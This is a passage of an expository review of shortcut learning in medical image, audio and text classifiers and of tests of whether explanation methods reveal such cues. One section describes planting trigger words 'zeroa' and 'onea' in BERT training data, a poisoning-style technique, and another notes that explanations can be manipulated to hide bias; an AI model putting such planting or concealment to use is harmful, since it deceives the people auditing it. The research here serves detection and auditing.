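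Whether asthma counts as a spurious cue depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says a later model of this kind is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, but needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatments.

The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky and used logistic regression instead. Nobody had shown that the networks had learned the asthma rule. Caruana argued that they probably had, since they learned from the same records, and that they might also contain other bad patterns that the rules had missed.

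No post hoc explanation played a part in this discovery, because the rules were the model itself. Caruana's later work uses models that are more accurate but still readable. In their basic form, they add up a separate curve for each item in the record:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

A doctor can check whether each curve makes sense. More advanced versions also include terms for pairs of items. Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* reports that these models are often as accurate as more complex kinds. In one trained on the pneumonia records, asthma again appeared protective, as did histories of chest pain and heart disease. Treatment may explain the last two as well, since doctors also worry about pneumonia in heart patients.

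### Hip fractures

Researchers found three more medical shortcuts without using an explanation method. For hip fractures they compared matched patients, for collapsed lungs they compared subgroups, and for skin cancer they compared pictures of the same moles with and without ink.

The first of these audits was a follow-up to the hospital study by some of the same researchers. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested whether a fracture detector relied on facts about the patient or the hospital's routines. They had 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. When they grouped the images by visual similarity, the groups mainly reflected which scanner had taken them. A model using the images could identify the scanner with an AUC of 1.00, X-rays that a doctor had marked as a priority with an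 AUC of 0.79, and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model using only hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

The team tested the fracture model on the same 207 fracture X-rays with different comparison groups to find out whether it relied on these variables. If the patients without fractures are similar in age to those with fractures, for example, estimating age can't improve the model's predictions.

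| Patients without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched for weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched for scanner and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing. It seems to have learned almost nothing about fractures themselves.

That may be partly because of how the team built the model. They took a network trained on everyday photos, shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, averaged the network's features over the whole image and fitted a logistic regression to those averages. This process could easily erase a thin crack but would preserve the general look of a scanner's images. Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had trained on X-rays from an Australian hospital, and its AUC remained 0.99 after matching.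 Badgeley's team had fewer variables to match for this model, so the test could have missed some shortcuts, but a shortcut would add less to the accuracy of a model that already detects fractures well.

The study also points out that doctors who use such a model may count the same evidence twice. If the model has already inferred from the X-ray that a patient has just fallen, a radiologist who knows about the fall will take it into account again. The team simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both. This small loss would occur even where the shortcut still works.

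### Chest drains and ink

Zech and colleagues had warned that a model might recognise a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reported evidence of this in a copy of *CheXNet* that Zech had made public. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, then recorded which cases in the test set had one.

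The model's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, against 0.87 overall. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The remaining patients are the ones who most need a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. (If the team compared both groups with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC should have been about 0.91, so the three figures probably don't rest on exactly the same images.)

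The gap alone doesn't prove that the model used the drain, because lungs that doctors leave undrained may have collapsed less and be harder to spot. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), pneumothorax models gave higher probabilities to X-rays with a drain even among patients without a collapsed lung, which differences in how far the lung has collapsed can't easily explain. Neither study included the more direct test of editing the drain out of an X-ray.

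Finding the drains took a radiologist's expertise, but a simple algorithm could have helped. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted the collapsed-lung images into clusters by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with the most errors and 84% of those in the cluster with the fewest. The algorithm doesn't show what distinguishes the clusters, so someone still has to look at the images.

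In skin cancer, the suspected cue was ink. Doctors often draw on the skin around a mole that worries them, so ink may appear more often next to melanomas in a collection of clinical photos. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues compared a classifier's scores for pictures of the same moles with and without markings. This design is strong because the mole is identical in each pair. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that the classifier in that study rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when they had markings next to them, and that it raised significantly more false alarms. The test only works for a cue that someone already suspects, but it needs no heatmap and directly measures the effect on the diagnosis.

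### Which laboratory made the slide

More recent audits have examined foundation models for pathology, which process microscope images of tissue and serve as the basis for cancer classifiers. The suspected cue is the medical centre that prepared the slide. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) points out that centres differ in their stains, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory routines. All of these can affect how a slide looks.

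De Jong and colleagues tested ten such models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). For each image, they found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

If 20 of the 50 neighbours show the same cancer and 40 come from the same centre, the index is 0.5. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1. For the other nine, the centre had at least as much influence as the cancer on which images the model treated as similar.

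*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) measured how tightly images from the same centre cluster together, and its results correlated with the robustness index. Such measures show that the centre is detectable, but they don't show that it changes a diagnosis.

De Jong and colleagues therefore also looked at mistakes. A classifier that labels an image by its nearest neighbours will get it wrong if many of them come from the same centre as the image but show a different cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a review of this work, reports that the errors were not random and that such neighbours accounted for them, so the centre did change some diagnoses. The same review reports that the centre could be predicted from all but one of the models with 93–99% accuracy, far higher than its effect on diagnosis would suggest.

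A larger study by Kömen and colleagues, also covered in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, found robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for 20 models, none of them fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation of 0.69). Even after the researchers standardised the stains and adjusted the models' outputs for differences between centres, accuracy fell from one centre to another.

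These tests used research classifiers and archived slides, so they can't indicate how many real patients would get a wrong diagnosis. As with the pneumonia model, that number would depend on how unevenly the diseases are spread across the centres in the training data.

### Diagnosing patients from silence

Researchers also train classifiers to detect illnesses from voice recordings. An earlier study found that a model could identify Alzheimer's disease in one widely used collection with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts alone. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) tested whether five other collections had the same problem, with background noise, microphones and other recording conditions as the suspected cues.

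One audit used software to cut the speech out of recordings, joined the remaining pieces together, and trained one classifier on the result and another on the full recordings. Jouaiti and Ma cite a similar test on X-rays, in which covering the lungs did not change the performance of some COVID-19 models.

The table gives the range of weighted F1 scores across three ways of turning sound into numbers. Weighted F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. One collection, UCLASS, includes only people who stutter, so its task was to identify where the recording took place.

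| Collection and task | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, slurred speech | 15 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 275 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 128 | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 |

The results for silence varied between collections, though Jouaiti and Ma conclude that it often worked as well as speech in all of them. The evidence for their conclusion is strongest in TORGO, where silence beat the full recording with all three methods. In Neurovoz, silence did almost as well as speech. In MDVR-KCL, it did much worse on the original recordings, as expected if the classifier relied on the voice.

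The depression scores are hard to interpret. About 76% of the speakers were not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Classifiers using the full recordings scored barely higher, so there was little performance above this baseline for a shortcut to explain.

The test groups were also very small. Jouaiti and Ma held out about a fifth of the speakers, three from TORGO and seven from MDVR-KCL, so one unusual voice or noisy room could change the score considerably. The "silence" may also contain information about the patient, since it may include breathing, which could be affected by an illness that affects the muscles used for speech. Jouaiti and Ma accept that they haven't identified the cues or shown that recording conditions account for all of the performance.

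For UCLASS, the result shows only that the recording site is detectable. In TORGO and Neurovoz, the silent parts helped predict the diagnosis itself, so a classifier trained on those recordings could use the silence to improve its predictions.

Jouaiti and Ma used an explanation method only for TORGO. Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among its features by averaging how much the prediction changes when each feature is added, over every possible order of adding them. The features with the most credit were measures of loudness, which could have been the shortcut because loudness depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker as well as on the voice. After the researchers adjusted all the recordings to the same volume, the classifier scored 0.92 on silence, compared with 0.90 before. The classifier may have used loudness as one of its cues, but it could do just as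 well without it.

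## Experiments with planted cues: can explanations find them?

Nobody knows every cue that a real model uses, so there is no way to count the shortcuts that an audit misses. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue themselves. They train one model to rely on the cue and another to ignore it, confirm that the training worked, and then check whether the two models' explanations differ. This comparison wasn't possible in the husky–wolf experiment, which had only a model that relied on the cue.

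The best-known experiment with both kinds of model comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture. They ask whether an explanation method would reveal the problem before a hospital starts using the model.

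### Making a model with a known flaw

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The cues they planted were a small hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, and a slight background blur. They tied each cue to a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag went with the pre-puberty class.

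A network trained on such data might still ignore the cue, so the team measured each model's reliance on it with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model had put in some other class, added the cue, and calculated

spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class / all images tested

If adding the tag to 1,000 hand X-rays makes the model call 900 of them pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. The team counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. Lapuschkin and colleagues did a small-scale version of this test when they pasted the copyright tag onto a photo of a car. Anyone who can calculate the score already has a direct test for the shortcut and hardly needs a map, so explanations are most useful when nobody has thought of the cue.

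### Three kinds of explanation

Four of the methods tested produce attribution maps from gradients. The simplest marks each pixel i by how much the class score f would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker:

map value = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

SmoothGrad averages these maps over many copies of the picture with random noise added. Integrated gradients is similar to expected gradients, which DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 X-rays, but it blends from a single reference image, here a black one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

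TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist". The user collects images that show the concept, and a linear classifier learns to separate them from other images using the numbers inside the network. The classifier's weights give a direction v that points towards the concept. For an image x, the sensitivity of the class score is

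sensitivity = ∇h(x) · v

where ∇h(x) is how the score changes with the network's internal numbers. A positive value means that making the network's representation of the image more tag-like raises the score.

The remaining method ranks the training images by their influence on one prediction. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test image would change if a particular training image counted for more, without training the model again:

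influence = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(training)

Each ∇ℓ describes how the loss on that image changes with the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. Roughly, a training image has a large influence if learning from it changes the weights in a way that changes the loss on the test image. If nearly all the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray have tags, the model may be relying on the tag.

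### The hospital tag

To compare maps, the team used structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look that equals 1 when they are identical. They treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They ran three main tests:

- The known-cue test compares the bad model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score is good.
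- The unknown-cue test compares the bad model's map of an untagged image with the normal model's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because someone who has only untagged images would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm test compares the normal model's map of a tagged image with the ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score is bad, because the normal model doesn't use the tag.

The table gives the average results for hand X-rays, with the known-cue result for the blurred background in the last column.

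| Map | Tag, known cue | Tag, unknown cue | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag when it was in the picture and the model used it, but they marked it only somewhat less when the model ignored it. The two results were almost the same for the dog photos. With the plain gradient, the normal model's maps resembled the tag-only map slightly more (0.76) than the bad model's maps did (0.71). Someone who saw the tag marked could not safely conclude that the model depended on it.

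The unknown-cue result is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no sign of a cue that is missing from the picture. Yet three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the team's own scale, so the two models' maps of untagged X-rays did look different. The team doesn't report how similar the maps of two normal models are, so we can't tell whether these differences were related to the tag. The conclusion is probably still right, because an engineer with one model and no tagged images has nothing to compare the maps with and no tag in the images for them to highlight.

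TCAV did better on false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, and it did not indicate that the normal model used them. But when the team tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between the bad model and the normal one. This doesn't show that the scores were the same, but it gives an auditor little to go on. TCAV tests only the concepts a user supplies, so it can identify a hospital tag as the shortcut only if someone includes the tag in the list.

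The influence rankings had a similar limitation. When the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it for models that relied on the cue than for models that did not. But the bad models did better than the normal ones on a common check of such rankings, which is whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image. A model that matches tagged pre-puberty X-rays to other tagged pre-puberty X-rays would score very well on this check.

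### The blurred background

The maps mostly failed to detect the blur, even though the team knew where to look. For hand X-rays the known-cue scores were between 0.13 and 0.21, and for dogs they reached only 0.35. An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on hand X-rays, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. TCAV also detected the blur poorly when the team tested for it directly. Only the influence rankings responded to it, and only for blurred test images.

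A blur is hard to show on a map in any case. Even an ideal map would highlight the background without indicating that its sharpness mattered. The sepia photos that Ribeiro and colleagues mentioned as a problem for LIME pose a similar difficulty.

Adebayo and colleagues looked at a method that might help find unknown cues because it generates concepts automatically. It cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

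### What 200 people made of the explanations

The team then ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers, and the researchers told a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or predictions with no explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

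| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Bad model, not told | Bad model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the possible cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the bad model, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who didn't know about the cues.

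The paper's own table is slightly more favorable to the explanations than that. Among people who had heard nothing about spurious cues, those who saw any of the three kinds of explanation rated the bad model 3, while those who saw none rated it 4. The paper marks all three differences as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, people still rated the normal model 4, so these explanations didn't just make them warier of every model. The influential images may have, since people who saw them rated both models 3.

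A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer who felt neutral about the knee model might well approve it. So the explanations seem to have raised some doubt without leading to rejection. I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from one-point differences in these medians.

The people who knew about the cues but saw no explanations rated the bad model 4 and the normal one 3, when the bad model should have scored lower.

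Such ratings may also not show what people noticed. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), participants called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants for their reasons but report only the ratings.

In their main study, Sixt and colleagues tested whether people could tell which features a model used. They drew two kinds of abstract animal that differed in the position of their legs, and made colour and block shape partly predictive too. Each of 240 participants saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five named features was relevant. The simplest kind was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's output, with no explanation method. After the researchers excluded careless answers, people with the grid were right 81% of the time. People with counterfactuals,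 which are pictures altered step by step to change the prediction, were right 85% of the time, not significantly more often. People with automatically discovered concepts were right 32% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

The counterfactuals did help with the colour cue, which 82% of people judged correctly, compared with 59% with the grid. But they also changed the background very slightly, and some people took this to mean that the background mattered. With the counterfactuals, 79% judged the background correctly, compared with 96% with the grid.

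### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied to Adebayo and colleagues within the year. Their paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that the similarity measures are almost impossible to interpret. They made artificial heatmaps for an imaginary perfect method and for one that produced only noise. On the known-cue test, the perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the unknown-cue test, the perfect maps scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996. Measures that barely separate perfect maps from noise can't support strong conclusions in either direction, and this includes the false-alarm scores.

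Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether it came from a model with a shortcut. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind. Its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance level.

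The pictures were simple computer-drawn shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise. On a set of three-dimensional shapes, integrated gradients maps scored between 0.987 and 1.00. They scored about as well on pictures that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it, where a person would see nothing wrong. On a set of flat shapes, the maps scored between 0.59 and 0.69 for such cue-free pictures, so the result depends heavily on the data.

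This shows that a map can contain traces of a shortcut that isn't visible in the picture, but it doesn't give the engineer a way to read them. The second classifier learned from 140 models labeled by whether they had one particular cue, whereas an engineer has one model and no label. The cue was "unknown" only in that nobody described it to the classifier. The classifier may also have picked up some general difference between networks trained on altered and unaltered pictures, which would not carry over to other cues.

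### Maps that highlight whatever stands out

The false alarms matter more for the earlier audits, because several of those audits began when a map highlighted a tag or marker. In the most careful recent test, *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photos. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it did not predict the class. The third version had no watermarks.

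The networks trained on the first version did learn the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photos and 0.79 on photos where the watermark was equally common for both animals. Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to every network, including LRP with the settings that had produced the horse-tag maps, and calculated

relative importance = average importance inside the watermark's area / average importance over the whole picture

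With a watermark in the picture, this was about 2 for all three kinds of network, including those trained without watermarks, compared with about 1 when there was no watermark. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Only 2% to 3% was explained by whether the network had learned the watermark as a cue or had been trained with it equally often on both animals.

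In a further test, the team reversed how the pictures were stored, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones had low numbers. The pictures looked the same and the networks did equally well, but several methods now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the reference. If the reference is all zeros, a bright pixel stored as a number near zero gets little importance, however the network uses it.

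The study covers only one network design with default settings. The watermark indicated the correct class for only 80% of the photos, so even the networks that used it must also have relied on the animals, which would narrow the difference between the maps. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class, and signed maps might separate the networks better. Still, a person looking at one of these maps would have concluded every time that the network relied on the watermark, and would have been wrong about two of the three kinds of network.

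For the horse photos, the map drew attention to the tag, but it might have done the same for a classifier that ignored the tag. The edits, which removed the tag and pasted it onto a car, established that the classifier used it.

Other false alarms occur because a feature unrelated to the answer can still improve a model's predictions. Suppose one sensor measures a tumour's brightness plus the glare in the room, and another measures only the glare. The best model subtracts the glare, so it gives the glare sensor a large weight although glare has nothing to do with tumours. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* reports that many explanation methods highlight such features, and warns that a doctor who sees one highlighted may wrongly conclude that the model is untrustworthy.

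Explanation maps have done better in other tests. Sun (2023) reports in *Right for the Wrong Reason* that SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, and a classifier designed to be interpretable could both reliably identify models that relied on planted cues. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a patch to some of the training photos of dogs and then put the same patch on photos of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the method's maps concentrated increasingly on it. The patch looked the same throughout, so its visual prominence alone is unlikely to explain the trend.

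Looking at many maps together may also help. In the watermark study, the networks that had learned the cue gave it slightly more importance on average. The difference was too small to see in a single map but far too consistent to be due to chance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes a test that uses many maps. The test divides each image into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and compares three models' rankings across a whole dataset. This requires suitable comparison models, which the engineer in the knee example doesn't have.

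### Nonsense words in movie reviews

Shortcuts in text should be easier to find, as the newsgroup headers were. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) describe experiments they ran at Google with Jasmijn Bastings and others. The team inserted two made-up words, "zeroa" and "onea", into some of the movie reviews used to train the language model BERT. If both words appeared, their order determined whether the label was positive or negative. If only one appeared, it had no bearing on the label. The trained model classified 100% of the altered test reviews correctly, while a model trained on the original reviews did no better than chance on them, showing that the first model had learned the shortcut.

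The researchers then checked how often each method put the made-up words at the top of its ranking.

| Method | Share of top-ranked words that were the planted ones |
|---|---|
| Gradient (overall size) | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.31 |

The best and worst methods here start from the same gradient but reduce it to a single number per word in different ways. Filippova and Ebert recommend the best method for BERT models of this kind, but they also found that a method that works well for one model may not work for another, and that text length matters. Even the placeholder that LIME substitutes for hidden words could change the ranking. Single planted words were easy to find, which fits the success with "Posting" and "Host", but pairs of words were harder for some methods.

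A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't run this comparison on their own model, so they can't tell which method to believe when two disagree. Adebayo and colleagues also cite evidence, including Slack and colleagues (2020), that people can manipulate explanations, which could let a developer deliberately hide a bias.

### Newer methods

Much of the work since then tries to identify a specific cue and then test whether the model relies on it. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for candidate cues in text classifiers and screens each one on real training examples where the cue is present but the label is not the one it usually goes with. If the model relies on the cue, it should predict the usual label more often in these examples than in comparable ones without the cue. For the wolf classifier, this would mean checking whether it labels huskies in snow "wolf" more often than huskies on grass. Only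 the cues that pass are then tested with edited texts. The screening needs counterexamples, and the 20 photos that Ribeiro and colleagues used for training had none.

Counterfactual pictures can also expose a cue. Delzer and Bender show one for a smile classifier. To turn "not smiling" into "smiling" with the smallest change, the method made a watermark more visible and did not alter the mouth. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) automates the inspection by running such pictures through other classifiers to detect what else has changed. When the researchers deliberately mixed an eyebrow classifier into a smile classifier, the relative change in the eyebrow score was 0.97, against 0.01 for the unmixed version. This check covers only features that have their own classifier, so it again depends on a list that somebody drew up.

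*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests a method that has to describe the cue in words without a list of candidates, which is closer to the engineer's problem than most of the earlier tests. The researchers planted background sounds and counted a shortcut as learned only if the model did significantly worse once the sound was removed. For each learned shortcut, the method passed only if it produced a description that matched the planted sound.

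*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies models that process a picture and a text together, such as an X-ray and its report. Its method measures how much each contributed to a prediction and flags cases that depart from the usual pattern. When the researchers planted a hospital token in the X-rays, the picture replaced the text as the main influence. The method flagged every image shortcut tested and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. But it needs a set of ordinary cases to define the usual pattern, so reliance on the token might look ordinary if every X-ray from a hospital carried it.

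### Back to the snow

Snow was a nearly ideal cue for an explanation to reveal. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) pointed out that finding such an obvious bias in such a simple classifier might be weak evidence that explanations can find biases in harder cases.

Within those limits, the result seems to hold up. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky–wolf test with the comparison groups that the original lacked. Participants studied photos along with a biased model's predictions, then had to predict, without explanations, how the model would classify new photos. While studying, some saw attribution maps, some saw no maps, and some saw a placebo map of whatever naturally catches the eye. Each person was in only one group, so nobody could improve just by seeing the same pictures twice.

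By the third session, people without maps correctly predicted the model's output 63% of the time, and people with the placebo did so 61% of the time. People who had studied Grad-CAM maps, which are related to the class activation maps in the hospital study, were right 84% of the time. In that session, people who had studied any of the six kinds of map beat both comparison groups, though with one kind the lead was only five points. The advantage disappeared when Colin and colleagues used ImageNet photos, half of which the model had misclassified. With those photos, no method improved on having no explanation across the three sessions combined.

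Ribeiro and colleagues also showed the original students a husky on snow, among the ten photos, with the map for "wolf", the class associated with snow. This met the two conditions that Adebayo and colleagues set for confirming a visible cue with a map: an image that contains the cue and an explanation of the class associated with it. When van Busschbach ran LIME on a husky without snow, the map was blank.

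## Do explanations warn of errors at a new hospital or help clinicians?

A doctor using a model needs to know whether its prediction for a particular patient is right, and knowing that the model uses a shortcut isn't enough to tell. In the invented wolf collection, the snow rule labels 500 photos "wolf". An accurate map would highlight snow in all 500, but 475 of them show wolves. Someone who rejected every prediction with snow on its map would lose 19 correct predictions for each mistake avoided. Models without shortcuts also make mistakes. If one classifies a harmless shadow in the lung as pneumonia, its map will highlight the lung and look sensible.

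Developers still offer heatmaps as a safeguard for individual predictions, assuming that a doctor will notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of an image.

### Looking for errors at three hospitals

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether wrong predictions have less plausible saliency maps. The researchers trained two networks on NIH chest X-rays: a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and passes information between them. They tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network decided whether each X-ray showed each of up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. When a network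 reported a finding (a "flag"), it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the network and the hospital.

The main explanation method was Grad-CAM, a more general form of the class activation maps that Zech and colleagues used. It starts from the same grid of pattern strengths near the end of the network and calculates

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Xₖ(i, j))

Xₖ(i, j) is again the strength of pattern k in cell (i, j). The weight αₖ is how fast the class score changes with that strength, averaged over all the cells. Negative totals are set to zero, so the map shows only evidence for the finding.

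For this convolutional network, the result is the class activation map without its negative values. The cells of the full map add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a fixed factor. A map therefore shows where the evidence for a prediction lies, but it isn't an independent check on the prediction because both come from the same numbers.

To measure how plausible a map was, the team used a program to outline the chest in each X-ray and calculated

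anatomical enrichment = share of attribution inside the chest / share of the image the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1, and a map that marks only the corners scores 0.

The maps were often in the wrong place. Radiologists had outlined 520 findings in the Stanford X-rays, and other radiologists had marked the most representative point of each. The other radiologists' points fell inside the outlines 88.8% of the time. The peak of the Grad-CAM map did so 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Results varied greatly between findings. The convolutional network's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts, which are large targets, in the NIH X-rays, but only 5.3% of cases of thickened lung lining in those from Hanoi.

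For the convolutional network, the maps' median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct and incorrect flags. Even imprecise maps could have been useful if they had differed between the two.

The table gives the AUC for separating right flags from wrong ones by enrichment alone, and the change in AUC when the team added enrichment to an error detector that used the model's confidence. The detector measured how far a prediction was from the cut-off for a flag, and how much the prediction changed when the team mirrored the X-ray. The team calibrated the detector on NIH patients, as a developer might before another hospital installs the model.

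| Hospital | Convolutional, enrichment alone | Convolutional, change | Transformer, enrichment alone | Transformer, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | +0.002 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | −0.009 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | −0.023 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Even the best of these changes is negligible, and the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any hospital. The distance from the cut-off worked better by itself, with still modest AUCs between 0.61 and 0.69.

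In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest enrichment lowered this to 50.3%, so enrichment gave some information about which flags were false, but keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered it further, to 42.1%. At NIH, selecting flags by enrichment slightly raised the false share, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Adding enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi because the link between plausible maps and right answers had reversed. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the detector rated such flags as more likely to be errors. In Hanoi, they were more likely to be right. Enrichment scores from LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction, so Grad-CAM wasn't the cause.

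Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose that maps for enlarged hearts are concentrated on the chest, maps for lung nodules are more spread out, and most heart flags are right in Hanoi but wrong at NIH. Concentrated maps would then go with right answers in Hanoi and wrong answers at NIH, even if the maps never separated a right heart flag from a wrong one. Within single findings, enrichment was almost useless at both hospitals, with median AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53. Label quality may also have contributed, because the NIH labels came from automated searches of radiologists' reports, and some of the "wrong" flags there are probably real findings that the labels missed.

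When Chapagai and colleagues recalibrated the detector with labeled cases from each hospital, enrichment still didn't help identify false flags. It helped somewhat in identifying findings the networks had missed, raising the AUC by 0.030 and 0.052 at Stanford and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. But a system that shows heatmaps only for positive predictions would never show a doctor the maps for missed findings.

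Such misses can be a serious problem at a new hospital. With cut-offs chosen at NIH, the convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUC of 0.83.

The study can't show whether the maps would have exposed a shortcut, because the team neither planted nor identified one in the networks. A chest drain lies largely inside the outlined region, so a network that relied on it could still produce plausible maps. Many of the errors may have been unrelated to shortcuts. Enrichment also reduces a map to one number, whereas a radiologist would see its shape and could compare it with the X-ray. The team did not test how radiologists would use the maps.

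### Clinicians with a biased model

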